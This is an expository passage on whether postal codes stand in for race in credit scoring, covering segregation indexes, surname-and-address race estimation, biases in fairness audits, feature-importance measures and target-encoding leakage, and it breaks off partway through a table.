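**Being a proxy and being used as one.** Tschantz separates two statements. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about a correlation in the world, and it can be true even if no lender uses ZIP codes. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about a particular model. To find out whether a model uses the code at all, someone can change only the code on an application and see whether the score changes. Cherry's score would have changed, since a neutral rating for her ZIP code would have got her the card.

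Amoco's system used the applicant's ZIP code, but that does not establish that it used the code in place of race. To do so, the model would have to rely on the code because it correlates with race, which is true under the wealth explanation but not the factory one. Tschantz suggests refitting the model to data in which the code and race are not linked. He warns that there is no standard way to remove the link, and that doing so may also remove the link between the code and default. He concludes that no single definition of "proxy discrimination" is clearly correct, and that the term is better used as a name for a group of related worries than as a rule for deciding which features to ban.

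### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks lenders should never judge people by their neighbours will object to the postal code even if it predicts default only because a local factory closed. Someone who cares only about accuracy may accept it even if the reason is the wealth gap. Most people are somewhere in between, and their answer depends on why the postal code predicts default.

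The case for barring the postal code is stronger if the code reveals much about race that the rest of the file does not, and if it stops predicting default among borrowers of the same race. Keeping it makes sense only if it still improves predictions once the lender knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and by enough to change who gets a loan or what they pay. Gillis and others who want to judge the whole model expect the gap between racial groups to remain when a lender drops the code, because other features carry much of the same information. If dropping it narrowed the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy, banning it would be worthwhile.

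## How much a postal code reveals about race

A postal code predicts race better where people of different races live in separate areas. Sociologists have long measured that separation with indexes of residential segregation, which also measure how well someone could guess a person's race from the area alone.

In an invented town, 300 Black people and 700 white people apply for loans. The town has two postal codes, A and B.

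| | Area A | Area B | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| White applicants | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Black share | 60% | 10% | 30% |

### The dissimilarity index

The most common measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, compares each area's share of one group with its share of the other:

D = ½ Σ |bᵢ / B − wᵢ / W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white people in area i, and B and W are the totals for the town. Area A has 80 per cent of the Black applicants and 22.9 per cent of the white ones. Area B has the other 20 per cent and 77.1 per cent. So:

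D = ½ (|0.800 − 0.229| + |0.200 − 0.771|) = 0.57

The index runs from 0, when every area has the same racial mix, to 1, when no area contains both groups. It is also the share of one group that would have to move for the mix to be the same everywhere. In this town, about 171 of the 300 Black applicants would have to move from A to B.

Someone who knows only the postal codes might guess that everyone in A is Black and everyone in B is white. That guess would be right for 80 per cent of the Black applicants and wrong for 23 per cent of the white ones. The difference between those rates, 57 percentage points, equals the index.

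The two numbers always match if the guesser labels as Black everyone in each area that has a larger share of the town's Black people than of its white people. Each of those areas adds the difference between its two shares to the gap. The positive and negative differences cancel out over the whole town, so the positive ones add up to D, which is half the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs. No other rule based on area alone can produce a larger gap.

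The index also limits how far apart a lender can push the two groups' average scores by treating areas differently. If a lender takes 20 points off the score of everyone in A, Black applicants lose 16 points on average and white applicants lose 4.6. The difference is 11.4 points, or 20 × D. If the lender instead gave many areas different penalties, with 20 points between the harshest and the mildest, the average difference between the groups could not exceed 11.4 points.

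Amoco's ratings in Atlanta produced an estimated gap of about 0.4 between Black and white residents. The region's index was 0.774 in 1970, so ratings designed to separate the races could have produced a gap almost twice as large, at least if Amoco had rated areas as small as the districts used to calculate the index.

### Uncertainty about race, in bits

The dissimilarity index does not depend on the sizes of the two groups. If the town had only 30 Black applicants, 24 of them in A, the index would still be 0.57. But only 13 per cent of the applicants in A would be Black, so a guess that an applicant from A was Black would usually be wrong.

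Theil's index takes the sizes into account. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

E = −Σ πᵣ log₂ πᵣ

Here πᵣ is the share of people who belong to race r. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For the whole town, where 30 per cent of applicants are Black and 70 per cent are white, the entropy is 0.88 bits. It is 0.97 bits in A and 0.47 bits in B. Since 40 per cent of applicants live in A and 60 per cent in B, an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty remains once the postal code is known.

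The reduction is the mutual information between area and race:

I = E − Σ (tᵢ / T) Eᵢ = 0.88 − 0.67 = 0.21 bits

Here tᵢ is the number of people in area i, Eᵢ is the entropy there and T is the total population. Theil's index is the reduction as a share of the original uncertainty:

H = I / E = 0.21 / 0.88 = 0.24

In this town, the postal code removes 24 per cent of the uncertainty about an applicant's race. With only 30 Black applicants, it would remove just 0.04 bits, because there would be much less uncertainty to begin with.

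Learning that someone lives in postal code A raises the chance that they are Black from 30 to 60 per cent, but it makes their race slightly harder to guess, because 60 to 40 is closer to an even split than 70 to 30. All of the reduction in uncertainty comes from B, where nine in ten applicants are white. Guessing "white" for every applicant would be right 700 times in 1,000, while guessing "Black" in A and "white" in B would be right 780 times.

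A feature can therefore predict a person's race poorly and still affect the two groups very differently. Guessing race from the code would be wrong for 220 people, but a penalty on A would affect Black applicants three and a half times as often as white applicants.

### Segregation in American cities

In *Metropolitan Segregation*, Logan and Stults (2021) calculated dissimilarity indexes for American metropolitan areas from tract-level data in the 2020 census. The averages were 0.552 between Black and white residents, 0.453 between Hispanic and white residents and 0.400 between Asian and white residents. They weighted each metropolitan area by the size of the minority group, so the first figure describes the places where Black Americans tend to live. The invented town is about as segregated as those places.

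| Metropolitan area, 2020 | Black–white | Hispanic–white | Asian–white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | 0.766 | 0.611 | 0.358 |
| Chicago | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.404 |
| Los Angeles | 0.597 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
| Atlanta | 0.585 | 0.463 | 0.481 |
| Las Vegas | 0.374 | 0.409 | 0.272 |

Demographers usually call an index of 0.6 or more very high and one below 0.3 low. The best guess based on tracts would have a gap of 77 percentage points in Newark but 37 in Las Vegas. The same postal-code feature in a national credit model can therefore reveal much more about race in one city than in another.

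Logan and Stults also describe the index as the percentage of a minority group who live in neighbourhoods where the group is over-represented. That is a different quantity, which in the invented town would be 80 per cent, while the index is 57.

The average index of Black–white segregation was 0.668 in 1990 and has fallen steadily since. In Atlanta, it fell from 0.769 in 1980, the year Cherry lost her case, to 0.585 in 2020, so an address there reveals less about whether someone is Black or white than it did then. Hispanic–white and Asian–white segregation have changed much less.

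Logan and Stults also report that the average Black resident of a metropolitan area lives in a tract that is 41 per cent Black and 34 per cent white, while the average white resident lives in one that is 69 per cent white and 9 per cent Black. An address alone therefore usually leaves a lot of doubt about whether someone is Black.

The size of the group matters, as it did in the invented town. The Long Island suburbs of New York have a Black–white index of 0.655, compared with 0.549 in Jackson, Mississippi, which means the two groups are more separated on Long Island. But the average Black resident lives in a tract that is 67 per cent Black in Jackson and 29 per cent Black on Long Island, because Black people make up a much larger share of Jackson's population. A guess that a Black resident's neighbours are also Black would therefore be right more often in Jackson.

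Segregation has been lower in some other countries. In *Residential Segregation by Skin Color in Brazil* (1992), Edward Telles used the 1980 census to study the country's 35 largest metropolitan areas. He found moderate segregation between white, brown and Black residents, well below American levels. Chicago's Black–white segregation index that year was 0.891. A Brazilian address then probably revealed less about race than an American one for an area of similar size.

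### Why smaller areas usually reveal more

Suppose the town splits area A into two postal codes. A1 has 190 Black and 10 white applicants, and A2 has 50 Black and 150 white. Nobody has moved, but the dissimilarity index rises from 0.57 to 0.62, and the share of uncertainty about race that the code removes rises from 24 to 43 per cent. The old code had combined a mostly Black neighbourhood with a mostly white one.

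Splitting an area cannot lower either index. If both parts have the same racial mix, the indexes stay the same, and if the mixes differ, Theil's index rises. This guarantee applies only when the smaller areas fit inside the larger ones. ZIP codes and census tracts cross each other's boundaries, so a ZIP code may follow a racial boundary more closely than the tracts around it.

*The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, by Carlson, Logan and Won, measures Black–white segregation at several scales. The smallest units for 2020 are block groups, which are subdivisions of census tracts.

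| Areas compared, 2020 | Dissimilarity index | Theil's index |
|---|---|---|
| Block groups across a metropolitan area | 0.608 | 0.389 |
| Block groups across the suburbs | 0.541 | 0.306 |
| Whole suburbs | 0.451 | 0.222 |
| Central cities against all their suburbs | 0.240 | 0.065 |

The middle two rows cover the same suburban population. Knowing which suburb someone lives in removes 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether they are Black or white, and knowing the block group removes 31 per cent. The suburb's name alone therefore provides almost three-quarters as much information as the block group.

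These figures do not include ZIP codes. A typical ZIP code has far more residents than a block group and about as many as a small suburb, so it probably also provides most of the information about race that a finer address would. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) cites supporting research on voters by Clark and co-authors, in which matching people to ZIP codes achieved most of the gain in accuracy from using location, although matching to census blocks gave the best results.

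Large areas also reveal a greater share of racial segregation than they once did. In 1940, almost all Black–white segregation in metropolitan areas was between neighbourhoods within the same city or suburb. Differences between central cities and suburbs, and between one suburb and another, made up only 5 per cent. Carlson and colleagues put that share at 49 per cent in 2020, after decades in which white families moved to the suburbs and many suburbs kept Black families out.

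Very small areas, such as British postcodes, can look segregated by chance. If people settled at random in a town that was 30 per cent Black, and each area had ten residents, the dissimilarity index would still average about 0.27. With 10,000 residents in each area, it would be below 0.01. The uneven mix in the small areas would help someone guess the race of current residents, but not that of the next person to move in.

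### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors who have no record of applicants' race often estimate it from address and surname. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study racial disparities in health care. The CFPB used it in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applies it to voters in California, where registration does not record race.

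The formula is:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ Σ [P(race | surname) × P(area | race)]

The sum in the last part covers all racial groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For an applicant in area A of the invented town, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Look up the surname.** The Census Bureau publishes the racial mix of people with each common surname. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with this applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white.
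2. **Look up the area.** Area A has 80 per cent of the town's Black applicants and 22.9 per cent of its white ones.
3. **Multiply.** For Black, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.320. For white, 0.6 × 0.229 = 0.137.
4. **Divide each result by their sum.** The sum is 0.457, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.320 ÷ 0.457, or 70 per cent.

Without the address, the estimate would be 40 per cent, and without the surname it would be 60 per cent. An applicant with the same surname in area B would have a 15 per cent chance of being Black.

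The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) proposes a correction for cases where this is false, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. The correction uses state voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

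The census surname table also leaves out rare names. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) reports that the table covers 162,254 surnames and 90 per cent of the population. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, point out that many of the missing names belong to minorities and that the census often undercounts minority groups.

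### Accuracy with and without names

In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues estimated race from the census tract alone for about 17 million mortgage applications whose applicants had also reported their race. They assigned an applicant a race only if one group's share of the tract was above a cut-off. A cut-off of 50 per cent left 6.5 per cent of applicants without a label. Raising it to 90 per cent left 63 per cent without one, so the tract could not support a confident guess for most applicants.

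A high cut-off can also leave out one group entirely. A cut-off of 80 per cent would label everyone in B as white and no one in the invented town as Black.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a method that estimates race from first names, surnames and ZIP-code areas. They applied it to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose registration records include the race they reported. The method's most probable label matched the reported race for 81 per cent of voters, compared with 67 per cent if everyone had been labelled white.

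Of the people the method labelled Black, 73.9 per cent were Black, a figure Xin and colleagues report as its accuracy for Black voters. The method correctly identified only 65 per cent of Black voters and labelled 140,072 of them white. It correctly identified 91 per cent of white voters, 79 per cent of Hispanic voters and 57 per cent of Asian voters.

The method, which uses names and ZIP codes, labelled 65 per cent of Black voters and 7 per cent of white voters as Black, a gap of 58 percentage points. The dissimilarity index gives the largest gap that a guess based only on census tract could achieve. In 2020 the Black–white index was 0.388 in Raleigh, 0.497 in Charlotte and 0.520 in Greensboro, so the gap could be at most 39, 50 and 52 points in those cities. Names therefore seem to add useful information even when the location is only a ZIP code. The comparison is rough because the index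 covers all residents, while the test covered voters, including many who live elsewhere in the state.

*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* finds that surnames alone identify Asian Americans well, because their surnames overlap little with those of other groups. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so an estimate of a Black applicant's race depends more on the address.

### How estimated race distorts an audit

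Estimates of race that are right for most people can still lead to wrong conclusions about discrimination, because the people they misclassify are not a random sample.

Chen and colleagues give an example of two neighbourhoods with 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and a lender approves everyone there. The poorer one has the opposite mix, and the lender rejects everyone. The lender therefore approves 70 per cent of the advantaged group and 30 per cent of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points.

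An auditor who labels each person by the local majority would count the 30 disadvantaged people with loans as advantaged and the 30 advantaged people without loans as disadvantaged. The auditor would therefore find a gap of 100 points.

The auditor could instead count each person partly in each group, using the probabilities as weights, as VantageScore did when it tested its score. In this example the weights give the correct gap of 40 points, because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike.

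When it does not, the weighted estimate is off by a predictable amount:

estimated gap = true gap − c / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of people in the advantaged group, and c is the average within-neighbourhood covariance between belonging to that group and being approved. If lenders approve white applicants more often than their Black neighbours, c is positive and the audit underestimates the gap, but if they approve Black applicants more often, the audit overestimates it.

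In the mortgage data, cut-offs overstated the Black–white and Hispanic–white gaps in approval rates, while weights understated them. The cut-offs left out Black applicants in more mixed tracts, who got loans more often than those in mostly Black tracts. The weights missed gaps within tracts; in most tracts, white applicants had higher approval rates than Black or Hispanic applicants. Lowering the cut-off reduced the error, but Chen and colleagues warn that this was because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen in other data.

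An auditor who knows the true race of even a small sample of people can estimate a racial gap in outcomes more precisely. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gap in two ways from each person's probability of belonging to a racial group. One uses the probabilities as weights, and the other fits a straight line to the relationship between the outcome and the probability. The auditor then uses the sample to check whether one estimate is too high and the other too low. If so, the true gap lies between them. In tests on voting data, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than ranges from earlier methods.

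Auditors also use regression, which estimates the gap between groups while holding other facts constant. Xin and colleagues show that when estimated labels replace true race, each group's result becomes an average of the true results of everyone who received that label:

estimated effect for label j = Σₖ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (true effect for group k)

The researchers added car insurance prices to their data on North Carolina voters. The prices were for a standard driver with good credit and a clean record, and varied only with ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. About 22 per cent of the people labelled Black were white, and 11 per cent of those labelled white were Black. This mislabelling alone would shrink the measured difference to $1.71.

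But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression with the estimated labels, the difference was $3.42, larger than the true one. Both the labels and the prices depended partly on ZIP codes, and Upstart would face the same overlap in testing a postal code. The method was more likely to label white people "Black" if they lived in mostly Black ZIP codes, where prices were higher, and to label Black people "white" if they lived in mostly white ZIP codes, where prices were lower.

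The errors varied with each area's racial mix. The method undercounted Black voters by an average of 541 per ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the statewide proportion, the method's count rose by about 22 relative to the true number. The distortion remained after adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, with a Black–white difference of $1.74 using reported race and $2.27 using estimated race. The unadjusted difference between Hispanic and white voters was instead smaller with estimated race ($3.32) than with reported race ($3.55).

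## Why location can rank high among a model's predictors

A postal code that reveals a lot about race still has little effect on credit scores if the model hardly uses it. Analysts estimate how much a model relies on each feature by ranking the features by predictive importance, and location sometimes ranks near the top. In *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020), Vilarino and Vicente built a ten-feature model in Brazil and found that the first three digits of the postal code were among the most important features. The code may rank high because it contains real information about repayment, or because of chance patterns in the data or a mistake in preparing them.

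### Three measures of importance

Many modern credit models consist of decision trees. A tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have paid late in the past year. At each step, the software tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest. A common method called gradient boosting adds together hundreds of small trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Vilarino and Vicente's model had 250 trees, each with at most three questions in a row.

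One way to measure a feature's importance is to add up the gain from every split that uses it. East and West, the invented ZIP codes with 1,000 borrowers each, have default rates of 10 and 4 per cent. Their combined default rate is 7 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.366 bits. A split that separates East from West lowers the average entropy to 0.356 bits, a gain of about 0.010 bits per borrower. Boosting software uses a somewhat different formula based on the same idea. It usually calculates gain from the same records it used to build the trees, so chance patterns in those records count as gains.

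Another method is to shuffle a feature's values among borrowers and see how much accuracy the model loses. Analysts often measure accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model uses only the postal code. Of the defaulters, 71 per cent live in East, compared with 48 per cent of the borrowers who repaid, and the AUC is 0.615. The analyst then shuffles the postal codes among the borrowers at random and scores everyone again. The AUC falls to about 0.5, and the drop of about 0.115 is the code's importance. The test works best on borrowers whose records were not used to fit the model. When a model has other predictors, shuffling creates unlikely applicants, such as someone with a rural postal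 code and a Manhattan house price, for whom the model may predict poorly.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide each prediction among the features. Suppose the average predicted risk is 7 per cent, and an applicant from East who has paid late gets a prediction of 20 per cent. The average prediction is 10 per cent for everyone in East and 15 per cent for everyone who has paid late. If the analyst considers the postal code first, it raises the prediction by 3 points, from 7 to 10 per cent. If the analyst considers it after the late payment, it raises the prediction by 5 points, from 15 to 20 per cent. The code's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 4 points, and the late payment accounts for the other 9 of the 13 points between 7 and 20 per cent.

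With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which the analyst could add them. Vilarino and Vicente give the formula as:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] ÷ C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets the same size as S. With ten features, there are 512 possible sets S for each feature. To rank the features, analysts average the size of each one's Shapley values over many applicants, ignoring their signs. The usual software for this is SHAP.

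None of these measures explains why a feature predicts default. In the case of East and West, all three would have the same values whether the cause was the factory closure or the gap in family wealth.

### What the application leaves out

Postal codes help to predict default partly because they correlate with things the lender does not record. Suppose that borrowers without savings default 12 per cent of the time and borrowers with savings 2 per cent, wherever they live, and that 80 per cent of borrowers in East have no savings, compared with 20 per cent in West. The default rates are then 10 per cent in East and 4 per cent in West. The postal code is therefore a useful predictor if the lender does not ask about savings, but it adds nothing if the lender does.

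A postal code can also rank high because it reflects differences in family wealth and job security. An application form usually asks for the applicant's income and employer, but not whether relatives could help with a missed payment or whether the employer is about to close. Wealth and job security also differ by race, so a postal code that stands in for them may partly stand in for race.

A postal code partly captures events that affect a whole area at once. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (Kündig and Sigrist, 2024) estimated how much default risk in each part of the United States was not explained by borrowers' credit scores, their loans or the state economy. This unexplained risk was high around New Orleans in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck, and in 2006. From 2008 it was high in California, Florida, Nevada and Arizona, where house prices had risen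 especially fast before the crash. In 2020 it was highest around New York City, which the Covid-19 pandemic hit early.

Foreclosures can also spread default by lowering the value of neighbouring homes. Kündig and Sigrist cite research that found the strongest effect on house prices within 300 feet of a foreclosed property. A ZIP code usually covers a much larger area, so it can capture this effect only roughly.

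Places that are far apart can have similar default risk if their residents work in similar industries. Fang (2026), in *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk*, linked each of 679 American counties to those with the most similar mix of industries. Linked counties tended to have similar levels of default risk that the borrowers' own files did not explain. About 85 per cent of a county's unexplained risk carried over from one year to the next. At that rate, about half would remain after four years, so an area's old repayment record may be a poor guide to its current risk.

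### Target encoding and small areas

Target encoding can push location up the rankings because an area's past default rate measures the same outcome that the model has to predict.

Builders of traditional scorecards often use a version called weight of evidence, which *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes. For each area, it is the logarithm of one share divided by another:

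weight of evidence = ln(share of all good borrowers who live there ÷ share of all defaulters who live there)

East has 48.4 per cent of the good borrowers and 71.4 per cent of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence is −0.39. West's is +0.59. To measure how well the feature predicts default, the builder subtracts each area's share of defaulters from its share of good borrowers, multiplies the result by the area's weight, and adds up the two products. The total, called the information value, is 0.23. Scorecard builders commonly treat a feature with a value below 0.02 as useless.

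These calculations take the past default rates as given, but in a small area the rate is a poor estimate. If the true rate is p and the area has had n borrowers, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an area's true default rate is 8 per cent, the standard error of its recorded rate is about 3.8 percentage points with 50 past borrowers and 0.4 points with 5,000. Among 1,000 areas with that true rate and 50 borrowers each, about 83 would record 2 per cent or less by chance, and about 44 would record 16 per cent or more. A model that used these recorded rates without adjustment would treat people in some areas as eight times as risky as people in others, although their true risk was the same.

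Builders reduce this noise by smoothing, which moves each area's rate towards the overall rate:

smoothed rate = (n × area's rate + m × overall rate) ÷ (n + m)

The builder chooses m, and smoothing then has the same effect as adding m imaginary borrowers with an average default rate to each area. If m is 200 and the overall rate is 8 per cent, an area where 8 of 50 borrowers defaulted gets a smoothed rate of 9.6 per cent instead of 16. An area where 800 of 5,000 defaulted gets 15.7 per cent, because there is much more evidence that its rate is high. A value of 200 is about right if the true rates vary between areas with a standard deviation of two points. If they vary more, a smaller m is better.

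*Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of preparing features that have many categories, using five machine-learning methods. Target encoding with smoothing or a similar safeguard gave the best results. Giving each category an arbitrary number or merging categories worked less well.

### When a borrower's own default enters the average

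A more serious problem arises if the builder counts a borrower's own outcome in the default rate for the borrower's area. *Team voyTECH* (2020), a data-science competition paper that gives postal codes as an example of a category, warns that target encoding leaks the outcome in this way unless the builder prevents it.

Suppose the true default rate is 8 per cent everywhere, and each postal code has only five past borrowers. For someone who defaulted, their area's default rate averages 26.4 per cent, because they are one of the five. For someone who repaid, it averages 6.4 per cent. The code appears to separate defaulters from the rest by 20 points, even though location makes no difference. If an area has a single borrower, its default rate is that person's own outcome, but with 50 borrowers in each area the false gap falls to 2 points.

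If an area's default rate includes the borrower's own outcome, the model gives that rate too much weight, and the feature ranks near the top. A new applicant has no outcome to include, so the accuracy gained this way disappears when the lender starts using the model.

Leaving each borrower out of their own area's average can still reveal that borrower's outcome to the model. In an area where 4 of 50 borrowers defaulted, a defaulter would get a rate of 3 in 49, or 6.1 per cent, and everyone else would get 4 in 49, or 8.2 per cent. A flexible model could use that small difference to identify the defaulters. A safer method is to divide the borrowers into several groups and calculate each group's area rates from the borrowers in the other groups. The builder can also calculate the rates only from loans whose outcomes the lender already knew when the borrower applied, because the lender will have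 only those outcomes when it uses the model.

Related testing mistakes can be large enough to change a conclusion about location. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several of them on 2,047 general-purpose datasets. Choosing among models by their results on the test records inflated the AUC by 0.040 on average, which is more than the gain from location in either Kündig and Sigrist's study or Fang's.

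### Thousands of chances to fit noise

A tree can also find false patterns without target encoding. A yes-or-no feature can split borrowers into two groups in only one way, while ten unordered categories allow 511 ways. Kündig and Sigrist's data cover 875 three-digit ZIP areas, for which the number of possible splits has 264 digits. The software can find the best split without trying every one by sorting the areas by default rate and choosing where to cut the list. But this also makes it very good at finding splits that exist only by chance.

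In the earlier example of 1,000 areas with 50 borrowers each, the true default rate is 8 per cent everywhere. If a tree separates the half of the areas with higher recorded rates from the half with lower ones, the two halves appear to have default rates of about 11 and 5 per cent, but new borrowers in both would default at a rate of 8 per cent. The gain from this split is 0.009 bits, almost as much as from the real difference between East and West.

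A ranking based on split gain would therefore put this useless code well above many useful features. Shuffling the code among new borrowers would expose the mistake, because accuracy would not fall. The analyst could also assign each borrower a random postal code, using the same number of areas, and refit the model. If the real code ranks no higher than the random one, its importance is probably noise.

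Simpler models have trouble with so many categories too. Kündig and Sigrist tried to give each of their 875 areas its own weight in an ordinary regression, but one software package ran out of memory and another gave unstable results. They instead used models that smooth the estimates by assuming that nearby areas have similar risks.

### Why a low rank can also mislead

A feature can rank lower when another feature carries the same information. If a lender added an exact copy of the postal code under another name, Shapley values would divide the code's importance equally between the two copies, and each would rank lower than the original did. If an analyst then removed one copy and refitted the model, accuracy would not fall, and the analyst might conclude that location did not matter.

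Real models contain many variables that partly duplicate location, including local house prices, local income and even the type of property. In Fang's model without counties, single-family houses had a lower default risk than condominiums, but the difference disappeared when Fang added an effect for each county. The type of property had apparently been standing in for location, because some counties have more condominiums than others. The estimated effect of borrowing a larger share of a home's value rose by about 16 per cent.

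One solution is to measure related features as a group. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) did this for a 79-feature model of American credit files by adding up the Shapley values of the 43 features that describe how much a person owes. Together they made up 49 per cent of the total. An analyst could do the same for the postal code, local house prices and every other feature that depends on the address.

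A postal code that ranks low can still carry race into credit scores, because the rankings measure only how much a feature contributes to predictions of default. Suppose the model takes five points off the score of everyone in area A of the invented town. The code would probably rank low, but Black applicants would lose an average of 2.9 points more than white applicants. A code can also rank low because other features already supply the same information about race.

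### Location in published credit models

The best evidence on how much location improves accuracy comes from models that researchers fitted both with and without it. Kündig and Sigrist and Fang fitted such models to loans from Freddie Mac, a company that buys American mortgages from lenders. All the models in this table also use the borrower's credit score and details of the loan.

| AUC on new data | Three-digit ZIP areas (Kündig and Sigrist) | Counties (Fang) |
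|---|---|---|
| No area effect | 0.7676 | 0.7634 |
| Area effect that stays the same | 0.7702 | 0.7688 |
| Area effect that changes each year | 0.7711 | 0.7816 |

Kündig and Sigrist used 538,942 mortgages, of which 35,923 defaulted, and predicted defaults one year ahead for each year from 2008 to 2022. Adding a fixed area effect raised the AUC by 0.0026, which was not statistically significant. With that increase, the model would correctly rank 26 more of every 10,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The model without area effects already included state unemployment and house prices, so the comparison measures only what a more precise location adds.

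They point out that small improvements can be worth a lot of money to a lender with billions of dollars in loans. The fixed area effect reduced the typical error in predicting a year's total losses from about $427 million to $418 million. The effect that changed each year instead raised the error to $562 million, partly because the model gave too much weight to the defaults of 2020 and predicted far too many losses for 2021.

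Kündig and Sigrist also combined area effects with decision trees, which raised the AUC to 0.7772. They did not fit the trees without area effects, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to location. In their SHAP ranking, the borrower's credit score came first, followed by the loan's interest rate relative to current rates, and then the loan's size relative to the home's value. The ranking covers only the trees, not the separate area effect, so it does not measure how important location was.

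Fang fitted a model to 91,563 loans from 2007 and 2008 and tested it on loans from the next two years. Adding county effects that changed each year raised the AUC by 0.018, a much larger gain than in the other study. But Fang estimated those effects from the older loans' records up to 2020, so the model may have used information about a county's later troubles that a lender would not have had when approving the loan. The fixed county effect, which raised the AUC by 0.005, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

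*Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) shows how much a variable's ranking can depend on the measure of importance. It describes a neural network, a flexible type of machine-learning model, trained on records of more than 120 million American mortgages. The network used 272 variables, including past default rates, house prices and median income by ZIP code. In one test, the researchers set each variable in turn to its average value for every loan and recorded how much the model's error increased.

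The model's error was 0.167 with all the variables. Without real data on state unemployment, it rose to 1.160, and without credit scores, it rose to 0.204. Without the change in local house prices, it rose only to 0.168. The ZIP-code default rates were not among the 29 most important variables.

The researchers then measured how much a small change in each variable affected the chance that a borrower who was up to date would fall 30 days behind. The change in ZIP-code house prices ranked seventh, the ZIP-code default rate for prime mortgages tenth and state unemployment only 21st. The rankings differ partly because the first test covered every change in a loan's status, including early repayment. It also removed one variable at a time without refitting the model, so the other ZIP-code variables could still supply much of the missing information. Setting unemployment to its average may have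 created combinations that were rare in the original data, which would exaggerate its importance.

Other studies report a high rank for location without testing whether it improves accuracy. Vilarino and Vicente used records of 98,698 people in Brazil, about a third of whom defaulted, and their model had an AUC of 0.74 on later data. They did not report the model's accuracy without location data. It is also easier for a feature to rank near the top of a list of ten than a list of 272.

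*Predicting Bank Loan Default with Extreme Gradient Boosting* (Odegua, 2020) found that location and age were the two most important features for predicting default on loans in Nigeria. That ranking deserves little weight, because the main dataset had only 4,368 loans and the study did not compare its model with one that left out location. The paper also reports an accuracy of 79 per cent, but its table of correct and incorrect predictions implies 97 per cent.

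Location on its own can be a weak predictor. *Life Style Levels* (2026) studied borrowers from L&T Finance, an Indian lender. The researchers divided 59 cities into 100-metre squares and described each square by the number and size of its buildings. A model that used only these facts and the city's name had an AUC of about 0.57, not much better than guessing. Each building feature had an information value below 0.02. In Mumbai, borrowers in the most densely built squares fell behind on payments about 20 per cent more often than the city's average borrower, but in New Delhi they fell behind slightly less often than average. A postal code's default history might have predicted better, but the researchers did not test it.

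A model can also be accurate without location. Albanesi and Vamossy knew each borrower's ZIP code but left it out of their model, which had an AUC of about 0.91, compared with about 0.85 for a widely used credit score on the same people. They did not test whether adding the ZIP code would have improved their model.

American lenders have a reason not to produce rankings of predictors that include ZIP codes. Chen (2018), of the bank Capital One, wrote in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* that a credit-risk model "has to avoid features like zip code" because they are highly correlated with race. Researchers therefore rely mainly on mortgage data, which often give only a rough location to protect borrowers' privacy. Kündig and Sigrist think exact addresses could improve predictions for mortgages, credit cards and student loans, but they had no data to test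 this.

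## Whether postal codes predict default because they stand in for race

The example of East and West showed that a postal code can get the same weight whether it reflects local conditions or race. In the invented town, where area A is 60 per cent Black and area B is 10 per cent Black, we can calculate how much of the weight comes from race and whom the model misjudges.

### Two towns with the same scores

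Suppose there are two versions of the town. In the savings-gap town, 12 per cent of Black applicants and 6 per cent of white applicants default, whichever area they live in, because Black applicants there tend to have less in savings. The lender does not ask about savings. In the job-loss town, many people in A have lost their jobs. Everyone in A has a 9.6 per cent chance of defaulting and everyone in B has a 6.6 per cent chance, whatever their race.

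| Share of applicants who default | Area A | Area B | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings-gap town: Black applicants | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Savings-gap town: white applicants | 6% | 6% | 6% |
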